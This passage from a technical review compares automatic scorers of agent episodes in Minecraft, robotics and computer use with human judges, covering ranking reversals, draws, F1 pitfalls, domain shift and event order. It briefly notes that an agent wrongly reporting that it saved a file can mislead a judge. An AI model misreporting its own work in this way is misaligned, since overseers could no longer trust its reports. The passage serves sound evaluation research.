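| True success rate | 30% | 25% |
| Successes passed, as a share of all episodes | 28.5% | 23.75% |
| Failures passed, as a share of all episodes | 3.5% | 15% |
| Reported success rate | 32% | 39% |

The scorer puts B ahead by about seven points when B is actually five points behind. Scoring more episodes would not help, because the error comes from the scorer's bias, not chance. Yet with half the episodes from each agent, the scorer would be right on 89%, which most people would call good agreement.

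Such a difference in false positives can easily arise when B's failures are better attempts than A's, because they are then harder to tell from successes. If the task is to build a haunted house with a zombie, for example, A might wander off into a field and build nothing, which any scorer can mark as a failure, while B might build a convincing ruin but leave out the zombie.

A scorer that is often wrong about individual episodes can still rank agents correctly. Suppose agent A succeeds in 30% of episodes and agent B in 25%, and the scorer passes 60% of successes and 30% of failures for both. It is right on only about 67% of episodes, but it passes 39% of A's and 37.5% of B's, which is the correct order. Equal error rates for the two agents preserve the order as long as the scorer passes successes more often than failures. They do shrink the gap, here from 5 points to 1.5, so it would take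 about 13 times as many episodes to tell the gap from chance.

A scorer's agreement with human labels on single episodes and its ranking of agents need separate tests. To test the ranking, people label a sample of every agent's episodes, and the tester checks whether the agents' success rates fall in the same order under the human labels as under the scorer. It also helps to list the scorer's error rates for each agent, since a large difference between agents could reverse their ranking even if it hasn't yet.

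In Lù and colleagues' results, a scorer reversed the experts' ranking of two agents on WebArena. The experts passed 42.3% of episodes by an agent built on GPT-4o and 33.3% of those by one built on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The scorer, which also used GPT-4o, passed 50.0% and 52.6%, overrating the GPT-4o agent by about 8 points and the Qwen agent by about 19. The percentages fit 78 episodes per agent, so the Qwen agent was only two episodes ahead by the scorer's count and seven behind by the experts'.

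The scorer also reversed the order of the same two agents on WorkArena++, a set of office tasks. Their success rates were 18.4% and 13.8% according to the experts, but 11.5% and 14.9% according to the scorer. The benchmarks' own coded checks also got both rankings wrong, so a hand-written test doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

A test with four agents has only six pairs, and getting all six right is weak evidence that a scorer works. The 17 agents in BEDD form 136 pairs, which is a more demanding test. Many of those pairs are easy, though, since almost any scorer should place an expert player above an agent that acts at random. The closely matched pairs probably matter most.

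### Ties and unclear episodes

Human judges often can't choose between closely matched agents. In the first BASALT contest, 80% of the answers were draws. In the second, draws ranged from 28% for finding a cave to 44% for building an animal pen. Milani and colleagues note that the change of judges between contests may explain part of the drop.

Testers often drop ties, since a tie has no winner for the scorer to predict. Zheng and colleagues let raters say that one video was better, that the two were tied or that both were bad, and tested AutoEval only on the 236 pairs with a clear winner. The resulting figure measures the scorer's performance only on pairs where people can see a difference.

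Excluding draws can greatly raise a scorer's measured agreement with human judges. About 37% of the BEDD answers are draws, which leaves 1,914 pairs with a winner. Suppose a scorer always names a winner and is right on 85% of those pairs. If draws are kept and counted as mistakes, its agreement with the judges falls to 53%. A reader who sees only the 85% would overestimate how well the scorer can separate similar agents. Tasks also lose different shares of their pairs, so finding a cave carries more weight in the average once draws are excluded.

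Dropping unclear episodes from a pass-or-fail test inflates the result in the same way. OSReward-Hard, a subset of the full OSReward set, consists mostly of episodes on which the three raters disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate model, was right on 89.7% of the full set and 69.7% of the hard subset, so it must have been right on about 97% of the other 735 episodes. Sun and colleagues would have reported that higher figure if they had dropped the hard episodes.

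A tester can avoid most of this by reporting the number of unclear cases and the figure with and without them. For comparisons, the tester can also count very close scores as a tie. For pass-or-fail labels, it helps to check what the unclear episodes have in common. If most of them are haunted houses without a zombie, the instructions probably didn't specify whether the zombie was essential, and the raters can relabel those episodes under a clearer rule.

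## How closely scorers have matched human judges

MineCLIP agreed almost perfectly with human judges in one published test and apparently did worse than guessing in another. The tests differed in their episodes and in the questions about them, as do most published tests of how well scorers match people.

### Passing and failing clear cases

Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on the four creative tasks on which they also trained agents. They used the 100 successful and 100 failed episodes per task that human judges had collected, with thresholds set by clustering. The results are F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

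| Scorer | Find a nether portal | Find an ocean | Dig a hole | Lay carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP, attention | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| MineCLIP, average pooling | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Plain CLIP | 48.7 | 98.4 | 80.6 | 54.1 |

On 200 balanced episodes, an F1 of 97.4 means about five mistakes. (Not all of the figures fit 200 episodes exactly. One mistake would give 99.5 and two would give 99.0, so 99.4 is impossible. The team may have scored somewhat fewer episodes than it describes, which would hardly change the conclusion.)

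A scorer that passed every episode would get 67, so plain CLIP was useless for portals and carpets. But it judged oceans almost perfectly without any training on Minecraft. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the game's oceans look like real ones, which is probably right. A near-perfect score on "find an ocean" is therefore weak evidence of any scorer's quality.

Average pooling ignores the order of the frames, but it did at least as well as attention on all four tasks. The order apparently didn't matter, because a single frame can show a portal, an ocean, a hole or a carpet.

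The make-up of the test set also helped. Clustering works best when the episodes split evenly into successes and failures, which an agent's own episodes rarely do. Because the judges put the set together, they may also have chosen clear cases, though this is a guess, since the paper doesn't describe the failures. If most of the failed carpet episodes have a bare floor, the test doesn't show how MineCLIP would score a floor that is three quarters covered.

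### Harder tasks

Fan and colleagues also tried five more complex tasks. They labelled 50 segments of YouTube video for each and ran the scorers on them "against a negative set", which they don't describe further. These are the F1 scores for building four kinds of structure and riding a minecart:

| Scorer | Farm | Fence | House | Minecart ride | Swimming pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP, attention | 78.7 | 91.4 | 63.7 | 95.9 | 85.0 |
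| MineCLIP, average pooling | 73.4 | 83.1 | 37.4 | 96.9 | 94.7 |
| Plain CLIP | 62.5 | 24.5 | 52.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 |

The attention version averages 83 on these tasks, compared with 99 on the four short ones. Its worst result is on building a house, where average pooling did worse than plain CLIP. Almost any 16 frames of a minecart ride will show the task because the rails stay in view, but 16 frames of someone building a house may show only a hand placing planks, which could equally be part of a barn or a bridge. That would explain the gap, although the paper doesn't analyse the mistakes.

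Labeling every test video a success would score above 63.7 if half of them were successes, but the paper doesn't report the share of successes. The videos also came from YouTube, like MineCLIP's training data, so recordings of agents would probably be harder to judge. Fan and colleagues describe the agreement on these tasks as generally positive but imperfect, and still consider human judgement an important alternative. Of the tasks they tested, "build a house" is the closest to building a haunted house with a zombie inside, for which MineCLIP would also have to detect the zombie.

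### Choosing the better of two attempts

Zheng and colleagues ran the test in which MineCLIP did badly. They collected 500 episodes of 60 Minecraft tasks by agents and human players, though their appendix describes ten episodes per task, which would make 600. Twenty experienced players who had passed a quiz about the game each spent an hour as raters. In the comparison test, raters watched two attempts at the same task, and the team checked whether each scorer picked the winner in the 236 pairs that had one.

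Besides MineCLIP, the team tested its own AutoEval procedure with three different models. MiniCPM is an open vision-language model, JarvisVLA was built to play games with a keyboard and mouse, and GPT-4o is the model that AutoEval normally uses. The table gives F1 scores by type of task:

| Scorer | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
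| AutoEval, MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| AutoEval, JarvisVLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| AutoEval, GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

AutoEval did best overall with GPT-4o, but MiniCPM beat GPT-4o by 18 points on crafting, and MineCLIP equalled it on mining. If the pairs were spread evenly, each type of task had about 47 pairs, so differences of ten points could easily be due to chance. The perfect scores on survival and exploring might not be repeated in a larger test either.

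The choice of model clearly matters, since the same procedure averaged from 60 to 84 depending on the model. The contribution of the written criteria is harder to judge because the paper's comparison table omits GPT-4o without them.

### What the 91.5% figure measures

Zheng and colleagues' abstract gives a higher number than any average in the table, "91.5% alignment with human ratings". The raters compared each pair on AutoEval's six dimensions, and the team calculated an F1 for each:

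| Dimension | F1 |
|---|---|
| Task progress | 84 |
| Action control | 96 |
| Error recognition | 86 |
| Creative attempts | 100 |
| Task efficiency | 92 |
| Material usage | 91 |

The mean of these six F1 scores, taken after the team removed ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad, is 91.5. This doesn't mean that AutoEval agreed with people on 91.5% of episodes. The relevant score for judging which agent got further with the task is the 84 for task progress.

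The perfect score for creativity is surprising, because AutoEval's ratings of single episodes differed most from human ratings on creativity. This may be because few pairs had a winner. The agents in MCU's standard benchmark averaged only about 6% for creative attempts, so in most pairs neither attempt would have shown any creativity. The remaining pairs may have been easy to judge, such as an inventive human player against an agent that did nothing creative.

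### How a scorer can get an F1 of zero

MineCLIP's 0 on exploring is possible, even though random guessing would pick the better attempt about half the time, because F1 counts correct answers for only one of the two outcomes. That outcome is success in a pass-or-fail test, but in a comparison it might be "A is better", and which video is called A is arbitrary. In describing the experiment, Zheng and colleagues don't say which outcome they used.

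Suppose a test has 20 pairs, and A is better in ten of them:

| Scorer's behaviour | Pairs right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 10 | 67 |
| Tosses a coin | About 10 | About 50 |
| Always picks B | 10 | 0 |
| Always picks the worse attempt | 0 | 0 |

A scorer that always picks B is right as often as one that always picks A, but its F1 is 0 because it never correctly picks A. MineCLIP could get an F1 of 0 regardless of what the videos showed if it gave both exploring videos the same score after rounding and the software counted a tie as a win for B or as a wrong answer.

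MineCLIP is less likely to have picked the worse attempt every time. To do so on 47 pairs, it would have had to score bad exploring higher very consistently, and reversing its choices would make it perfectly accurate. A third possibility is that the exploring category had very few pairs, or very few in which A won, so a handful of mistakes was enough to produce the result.

The published results don't show which of these happened. The score of 11 on survival may have a similar cause. The average of 34.6 is therefore a poor guide to how often MineCLIP picks the better attempt. Knowing the share of pairs it judged correctly would help.

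### Why MineCLIP's results conflict

Fan and colleagues, who developed MineCLIP, ran their test on four short tasks and asked for a pass or a fail on balanced sets of successes and failures. Zheng and colleagues, who developed a competing scorer, drew on 60 tasks and asked for the better of two attempts.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to MineCLIP's difficulty with complex events. That fits its design, but the type of task can't be the whole reason. MineCLIP got a perfect score for "find an ocean" but a 0 for MCU's exploring tasks, which include similar ones such as finding a forest or a village.

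The change of question probably explains part of the gap. Suppose four agents have to find an ocean:

| Episode | Human ranking | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the ocean | 1 | 0.60 |
| Reaches it after a long detour, then stares at it | 2 | 0.70 |
| Searches sensibly but runs out of time | 3 | 0.10 |
| Stands in a field | 4 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.4, this scorer passes both successes and fails both failures, so its F1 is 100. But it ranks the two successes in the wrong order, and the two failures as well, so it would get every pair wrong in a comparison test that never paired a success with a failure.

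A real comparison test would also include some pairs of a success and a failure, and this scorer would get all of those right. Zheng and colleagues mixed human players with agents that often fail, so their test very likely had such pairs. The change of question alone probably can't explain an F1 of 0. Either the score resulted from how the team calculated F1, or MineCLIP separated successes from failures less well on these episodes than on the first set.

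The best way to find out would be to run both tests on the same episodes. Until someone does, the second test is probably more informative for comparing similar agents, because their episodes will look more like its pairs than like a hand-picked set of clear successes and failures. The general finding that MineCLIP did much worse on the second test is more reliable than the exact figure of 34.6.

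### Graded scores

Zheng and colleagues also had raters score single episodes, and collected 227 ratings on about 50 tasks. AutoEval's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, slightly below the correlations between two raters (0.83 and 0.69). On the other dimensions, AutoEval's correlations with the raters ranged from 0.68 for error recognition to 0.76 for action control.

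AutoEval may agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The paper's p-values are consistent with about 105 episodes for task progress and 70 for creativity, so some episodes probably had more than one rating. With 105 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the task-progress correlation of 0.78 runs from about 0.69 to 0.85, which includes the agreement of 0.83 between raters. The interval for creativity is wider, from about 0.46 to 0.75.

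The robot test by Lee and colleagues, called RoboRewardBench, is much larger, with 2,831 episodes. The table gives the mean absolute error of some of the 22 models on the 1-to-5 scale, with separate figures for RoboArena, where the failures happened naturally:

| Rank | Model | Error overall | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
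| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Even the best model was off by two thirds of a level on average. The weakest probably did worse than always answering 3, which would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. Larger or more specialised models weren't necessarily better. GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

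The overall error is an average over the test's source datasets, so RoboArena counts for only about a twentieth of it despite supplying 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes. On RoboArena alone, Qwen3-VL does slightly better than GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3 Pro does much worse than both.

The human labels also differ between the two parts. People scored the RoboArena episodes themselves, but for most of the others they either confirmed a score that software had proposed or threw the episode out. Someone who sees a proposed 3 may accept it when they would have given a 4 unprompted, and throwing out doubtful episodes makes the test easier. The RoboReward models were also trained on scores proposed by the same software. This training reduced Qwen3-VL's error by 26% on the other episodes (from 0.894 to 0.660) but by only 9% on RoboArena. The 9% figure is probably a better estimate of how much closer the training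 brought the model to human judges.

Rocamonde and colleagues compared plain CLIP's scores with human labels for one task, a simulated robot kneeling. People labelled single frames as kneeling or not kneeling, and the team measured the disagreement with the *EPIC distance*. For this kind of task, it depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the scores and the labels:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

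The distance is 0 when the two agree perfectly, about 0.71 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are exactly opposed. Across four CLIP models, the distance fell steadily as the models got larger. The authors graphed the distances without giving exact values, and called their human evaluation "very basic".

### Pass-or-fail tests from 2026

*OSCAR* (2026) describes a model that generates videos of robots, and uses a vision-language model to judge those videos. The paper tests this judge on 100 real RoboArena clips, of which humans had labeled 50 as successes and 50 as failures. The judge saw the instruction and 32 frames, and matched the human label on 78 clips. It passed 33 of the successes and 5 of the failures.

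The paper concludes that the judge under-reports success. That is true for this set, where it would report a success rate of 38% instead of 50%, but it could over-report success for a weaker robot. If the robot succeeded 5% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, the judge would pass 3.3% of all episodes correctly and 9.5% wrongly, giving a reported success rate of 12.8%. At these error rates, the judge overstates any success rate below about 23%.

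*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public datasets, using the datasets' own success and failure labels. The models were nearly perfect when success meant that an object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, none scored above 0.60 in balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.50. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to predict success, unlike *OSCAR*'s judge.

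Models with extra training in detecting robot failures did worse in this test than their base models. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' results, but they tested their models on the same kinds of data they had used for training. Extra training may help mainly on familiar robots.

The results for RoboJev-27B, an open model trained on 52,598 episode records, fit this explanation. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from the same kind of robot as in training. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar labs or robots, the *AUROC*, which is the chance that the scorer rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.890 for RoboJev and 0.900 for the model it was built from. RoboJev's AUROC on familiar robots was 0.993. These are the developer's own figures, and a lab with a different robot should expect an AUROC closer to 0.890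 than to 0.993.

Computer-use agents leave a record of their screens and their written comments. In Sun and colleagues' test, most judges did little better than guessing on the hard episodes, and the ones that did better were too expensive to use for training. The most common mistake across models was to pass an incomplete task. Verdicts also depended more on the agent's text than on the screen, so an agent that wrongly reports saving a file can mislead the judge. A scorer given only the video and the task avoids this problem but loses any useful information in the text.

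These are the main results, with the reference that each study used:

| Study | Task | Human reference | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Four short Minecraft tasks | 100 successes and 100 failures per task | F1 | MineCLIP 97.4–100; plain CLIP 48.7–98.4 |
| Fan and colleagues | Five harder Minecraft tasks | 50 labelled YouTube segments per task | F1 | MineCLIP with attention 63.7–95.9 |
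| Zheng and colleagues | Picking the better of two Minecraft attempts | 236 pairs with a clear winner | F1 | MineCLIP 34.6; AutoEval with GPT-4o 84.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Rating one Minecraft attempt | 227 ratings by experienced players | Pearson correlation | 0.78 for progress; 0.63 for creativity |
| Lee and colleagues | Rating robot episodes from 1 to 5 | 2,831 scores given or confirmed by people | Mean absolute error | Best model 0.665; GPT-5 mini 0.691 |
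| Rocamonde and colleagues | Simulated robot kneeling | Labelled frames | EPIC distance | Smaller for larger CLIP models |
| *OSCAR* | Robot success | 50 successes and 50 failures | Accuracy | 78% |
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Robot success, contact-heavy assembly | Labels from the original datasets | Balanced accuracy | At most 0.60 |
| Chen | Robot success, unfamiliar labs or robots | Success labels for 459 episodes | AUROC | 0.890 |
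| Sun and colleagues | Computer use, hard episodes | Human-labelled recordings | Agreement with the labels | Near chance for most models |

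## Errors from unfamiliar footage, event order and small details

A scorer's average agreement with human judges doesn't show which episodes it will get wrong. Many of its mistakes come from its training footage or the way it processes video, and they happen even when no agent has been trained to maximize its scores. A user who knows these weaknesses can test for them with a few dozen edited videos.

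### Pictures unlike the training data

*Domain shift* is a difference between the footage a scorer was trained on and the footage it scores. A scorer learns which visual features tend to go with which words. In new footage, those features may be missing or may appear for some other reason. A Minecraft cow is a few boxes with a coarse texture, so it lacks most of the features a model would learn from photographs of cows.

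Unfamiliar footage may explain why plain CLIP failed as a reward in Minecraft. Agents rewarded only for success killed a spider in 47.8% of attempts, though the rate varied a lot between training runs. Agents guided by CLIP never killed one, so its reward was apparently worse than none. Fan and colleagues didn't test separately whether the creatures' unfamiliar looks were the cause, but that would fit Rocamonde and colleagues' result with realistic textures on a simulated hill.

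Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, compared real and simulated footage without training any agents. They filmed 810 videos of household tasks, such as slicing an apple, for which they also had videos from a simulated home. They then tested how well CLIP, GPT-4o and ViCLIP (a small contrastive video model) matched each video with its description. The models did better on the real footage, especially at recognising actions. The team thinks this is because the simulation looks less like the models' training data. Clearer filming may also have helped, since the team made sure a person could identify every real video correctly.

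Further training on the right footage can reduce the problem, as MineCLIP's much better results in Minecraft suggest. It is less clear how well MineCLIP handles variation within the game. Fan and colleagues tested agents in 27 combinations of weather, lighting and terrain that were new to them. The success rate at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to 55.9% for agents built on MineCLIP's image encoder, and from 72.7% to 16.7% for agents built on plain CLIP's. The smaller drop is mildly encouraging, because MineCLIP uses the same encoder as the first group of agents to score videos. But the experiment measured how well the agents played, not whether MineCLIP gives a night-time hunt the same score as a daytime one.

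### Jerky camera movement

Camera movement can also make footage unfamiliar. An agent in training picks its actions partly at random, and Fan and colleagues' agents could turn the camera by up to 60 degrees in a single step. Their videos were therefore jerky and disorienting, while the YouTube videos in MineCLIP's training data are mostly smooth. The team reports that this made the reward significantly worse but gives no figure.

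Their solution was an *action-smoothing loss*, which penalises the agent for changing its mind too quickly. If $\pi_t$ is the agent's probabilities over all possible actions at step $t$, the loss for a window of three steps is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t-2}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t-1})\big]$$

The loss is 0 when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. It doesn't remove every cause of jerkiness. An agent that always has a 50% chance of turning left and a 50% chance of turning right has a loss of 0, but its camera still swings back and forth.

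The smoothing loss changes the agent but leaves MineCLIP as sensitive to jerky footage as before. This matters when MineCLIP is the metric, because other teams' agents won't have trained with the same loss. An agent with jerky footage could score lower than a smooth one that finds the ocean equally often. A user can check for this by taking smooth recordings of successful episodes, shifting each frame by a small random amount, and measuring how far the scores fall.

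### One model, 23 sources of robot video

The robot test set by Lee and colleagues combines 23 sources, which between them cover 14 types of robot and many different rooms and camera positions. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.211 on one source to 1.366 on another. The lowest figure comes from only 19 episodes, and the next lowest is 0.283. The table shows three models on some of the sources:

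| Source | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | RoboReward, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin VIOLA | 0.283 | 0.283 | 1.200 |
| UCSD Pick Place | 0.510 | 0.370 | 0.100 |
| Berkeley MVP | 0.845 | 1.394 | 0.577 |
| Berkeley RPT | 1.174 | 0.395 | 0.674 |
| UTokyo xArm Bimanual | 1.366 | 1.789 | 1.394 |

RoboReward had the lowest error overall, but on Austin VIOLA its error was about four times that of the other two models. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of all 22 models on Berkeley RPT and one of the least accurate on Berkeley MVP. The camera moves with the robot in both datasets, so viewpoint type can't explain the difference. All three models did badly on UTokyo xArm Bimanual, where two arms reach for a towel and unfold it.

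Chance probably accounts for only 0.1 or 0.2 of these errors, since the last three sources have 71 to 86 test episodes each. But besides looking different, the sources contain different tasks and perhaps different shares of successes. A lenient scorer will look accurate on a source that consists mostly of successes, whatever the robot looks like. The spread is therefore probably larger than the effect of domain shift alone.

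A lab that picks a scorer by its overall rank could easily choose one that is off by more than a full level on the lab's own robot. Labelling about 70 of the lab's own episodes would be enough to detect an error that large.

### A door opened and then closed

A scorer that averages its frame embeddings, as one version of MineCLIP does, loses their order. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, one for "closed door" and one for "open door". A closed door is (1, 0), an open one is (0, 1), and a door that stands ajar is (0.7, 0.7). Two agents have to leave the door open:

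| Episode | Frames | Average embedding | Door at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door, then closes it | closed, ajar, open, open, ajar, closed | (0.57, 0.57) | Closed |
| Closes the door, then opens it | open, ajar, closed, closed, ajar, open | (0.57, 0.57) | Open |

Both episodes have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to "open door", although only the second agent succeeded. Any other order of the same six frames would give the same result.

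Scoring only the last frame would solve this case, giving the first episode a similarity of 0 and the second a similarity of 1. It wouldn't work if the task were to open the door and close it again, because an agent that never touched the door would produce the same last frame. It could also miss violations of rules about how an agent does its work. For example, BASALT's house-building task forbids harming the village, and a picture of the finished house may not show a trampled farm.

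MineCLIP's attention version can use the order of frames, but only within its 0.8-second window. Averaging the scores of all windows, or taking only the highest score, discards the order of longer events.

### The same steps in a different order

Wybitul and colleagues built their dataset to measure this weakness. It has more than 4,000 videos: over 3,000 from a simulated home, over 900 from the real world and 53 from Minecraft. Each video shows between one and eight actions in a row.

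In each *permutation problem*, two or three videos show the same actions in different orders, and the model has to match each video with its description. One video might show someone putting a fork in a sink, turning on the water and taking the fork out again. Another might show the person taking the fork out, putting it back and then turning on the water. Recognising the fork, the sink and the water doesn't help the model tell the videos apart, because all of them appear in both.

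CLIP and ViCLIP did barely better than a baseline that gives every video the same answer. CLIP's result was certain in advance because the team averaged its embeddings of 32 frames, which discards their order. GPT-4o, which received 16 frames and described them in words before choosing, did better on short sequences. Its score began to fall beyond four actions, and its score with eight actions was about half its score with two.

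The dataset also contains *general problems*, in which the sequences share some steps and differ in others. CLIP did well on these even with eight actions, since it could often pick the right description from the objects alone. A test made up of ordinary multi-step tasks can therefore make a scorer appear to follow the order of events when it doesn't. CLIP did better on general problems when given more frames, and model size apparently helped too. With eight frames each, CLIP beat the smaller ViCLIP, although only ViCLIP was designed for video.

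The weakness may be worse than these results suggest. Before choosing an answer, the team rescaled each score against the scores of the other videos in the problem, which greatly improved the results. A metric that scores one episode at a time would need a fixed set of reference videos to do the same.

These results are from 2024, and newer generative models may follow long sequences much better than GPT-4o did. The result for averaged embeddings will stay the same however much the encoder improves.

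### Mistakes and recovery

Order also matters when an agent undoes its own work. A robot's gripper above an empty patch of table could be about to pick up a bottle, or could have just dropped one. Zhang and colleagues point out that such similar-looking states can mean different things depending on what happened earlier. They also note that a model that needs the whole video is hard to use while the robot is still working. This limitation doesn't affect a metric, which can run after the episode ends.

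Few datasets label when real mistakes happen. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) present one called ReSTEP in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. It has 3,156 episodes of a single type of robot doing two tasks. In one, the robot centres a parcel, flips it to show the label and pushes it away. In the other, it picks up a medicine bottle, turns it so a camera can read its code, and puts it in a basket. Annotators marked the stages of every episode and the frames showing errors such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

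The team turned these labels into a progress value for each frame, which rises steadily through a stage, falls during a mistake, and then rises faster to reach the stage's final value by its last frame. Suppose a stage takes progress from 20% to 60% over 100 frames, or 0.4 percentage points per frame. If the robot drops the bottle at frame 50 and fumbles for 20 frames, progress falls from 40% to 32%, then climbs by about 0.93 points per frame to reach 60% at frame 100. The size of the fall depends mainly on how long the mistake lasted, not on how much work it undid, so these values are only a rough reference.

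ReSTEP also shows a problem with Value-Order Correlation (VOC), which rewards estimates that rise over time. If the robot really dropped the bottle at the third of four frames, estimates of 0, 40, 20 and 90 are correct, but their VOC is 0.8. A scorer that misses the drop and returns 0, 40, 60 and 90 gets a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the ranking of the estimates with the ranking of the labelled progress values. By that measure, the correct estimates score 1 and the others score 0.8.

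They tested their own estimator, REMORA, which keeps a memory of earlier frames and assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. A confusing frame might produce one peak at 20% and another at 80%. Averaging them would give 50%, which is wrong whichever peak is correct. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate, so it will usually choose 20% if the last estimate was 25%. The table compares it with a version that takes the median instead, and with SARM, an earlier estimator that they trained on the same progress values. Errors are in percentage points.

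| Estimator | Error, parcels | Error, bottles | Rank correlation, bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 3.31 | 0.959 |
| REMORA with the median | 1.09 | 6.04 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 1.77 | 3.47 | 0.978 |

Choosing the nearest peak nearly halved the error on bottles but made no real difference on parcels. Wang and colleagues link this to the mistakes, which appear in 25 of the 120 bottle test episodes but only one of the 196 parcel test episodes. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. REMORA had a slightly lower error on bottles than SARM but a worse rank correlation.

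Using frames from further back in time also reduced error. On parcels, the error was 1.49 points with four frames from the last 0.1 seconds, 1.20 with four from the last second, 1.14 with four from the last 3 seconds, and 1.10 for the version with a memory.

These averages don't directly measure how well an estimator detects mistakes. Error frames make up about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle task, so an estimator could miss every mistake and still have a low average error. Every episode also ends in success, so ReSTEP can't test whether a scorer recognises a failed attempt. Both estimators had trained on the same two tasks, and it is still unknown how a general scorer such as Robometer would do on these episodes, though that is now fairly easy to test.

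### Whether the target is there and how much has happened

Many scorers detect that an object is in view more easily than what has happened to it. To measure how much MineCLIP's reward depends on more than the target's presence, Jiang and colleagues collected 5,000 steps of an agent hunting a cow and correlated the reward with the cow's size in the picture. The correlation was 0.62 for the official MineCLIP, 0.66 for the version they retrained on cleaner data, and 0.81 for CLIP4MC, which they trained to account for size.

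A scorer that only detects whether a cow is present can also get a high correlation, so the 0.62 doesn't establish that MineCLIP tracks the distance to the cow well. Suppose the cow fills 0%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 3% of the frame at five moments, and the scorer returns 1 when a cow is visible and 0 otherwise. The correlation is 0.84, although the scorer gives a distant cow and a nearby one the same score. The 5,000 steps probably include many without a cow, and measuring the correlation only on steps where the cow is visible would show more clearly whether the score tracks distance. The team also estimated the cow's size with a modified MineCLIP, so the measurement isn't independent of the model it tests.

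An object's size on screen is a limited measure of success. An increase in size can show that the agent is getting closer to a cow, but a cow that fills half the screen may still be unharmed.

In Wybitul and colleagues' tests, CLIP and ViCLIP were worse at recognising an object's state, such as whether a lamp was on or off, than at recognising the object itself. They also did poorly at checking whether someone had carried out an action correctly, and even GPT-4o struggled with complex actions such as heating food. In one of the wrong answers in that test, a banana goes into a microwave that nobody turns on.

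Training on robot data doesn't necessarily solve this. Lee and colleagues describe three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained to judge a robot's progress:

| Task | What happened | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer out | The gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed | 5 |
| Pull the drawer out | The drawer opened | 2 |
| Put the toy monkey on the towel | The robot held the monkey above the towel | 5 |

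The team then asked the model to describe each video in detail. It identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans. But in the first case it described a firm grip on the handle and a successful pull, neither of which is clear in the video. In the third it described the robot placing the monkey on the towel. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. For the video of the successful drawer task, the description stopped with the gripper in front of the handle, as though the video had ended there. The descriptions came from a separate request, so they may not reflect how the model arrived at its scores, but they are still an easy way for a user to find out which detail a generative scorer got wrong.

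### Events between sampled frames

A scorer can't judge an event that none of its frames show. If an event is visible for $d$ seconds and the frames are $T$ seconds apart, the chance of catching it is $d/T$, or 100% if $d$ is larger than $T$. The table gives the chance of catching an event that lasts one second:

| Sampling | 20-second episode | 10-minute episode |
|---|---|---|
| 8 frames in total | 40% | 1.3% |
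| 32 frames in total | 100% | 5.3% |
| One frame every 1.5 seconds | 67% | 67% |

ViCLIP uses eight frames in total, while AutoEval uses one frame every 1.5 seconds. A fixed number of frames may be enough for a short robot task, but it misses almost all brief events in a long Minecraft episode.

Missed events matter most when they leave no trace in later frames, as when a robot drops a cup and picks it up again. A finished wall, by contrast, is visible in every later frame.

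Evaluators that sample frames are likely to miss crafting in Minecraft, because it takes place in a menu that may be open for only a second or two, and the result is a small icon. Crafting was AutoEval's weakest category with GPT-4o. But MiniCPM did much better on it with the same procedure, so missing frames are probably not the whole explanation. GPT-4o may also have had trouble reading the icons. A user can test whether missing frames are the cause by sampling more frames around the moment the menu opens and checking whether the verdict changes.

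### Four probes

To probe the scorer, the user takes a real episode that both the scorer and a human judge have passed, changes one thing about it, and scores it again.

| Probe | What to change | Correct result | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed video | Play the frames backwards | The score falls | Ignoring the order of events |
| Swapped instruction | Keep the video and change one requirement | The score falls | Detecting objects instead of the outcome |
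| Truncated video | Cut the video just before the task is complete | The score falls | Passing unfinished attempts |
| Changed camera or textures | Show the same events from another angle or with other graphics | The score stays the same | Domain shift |

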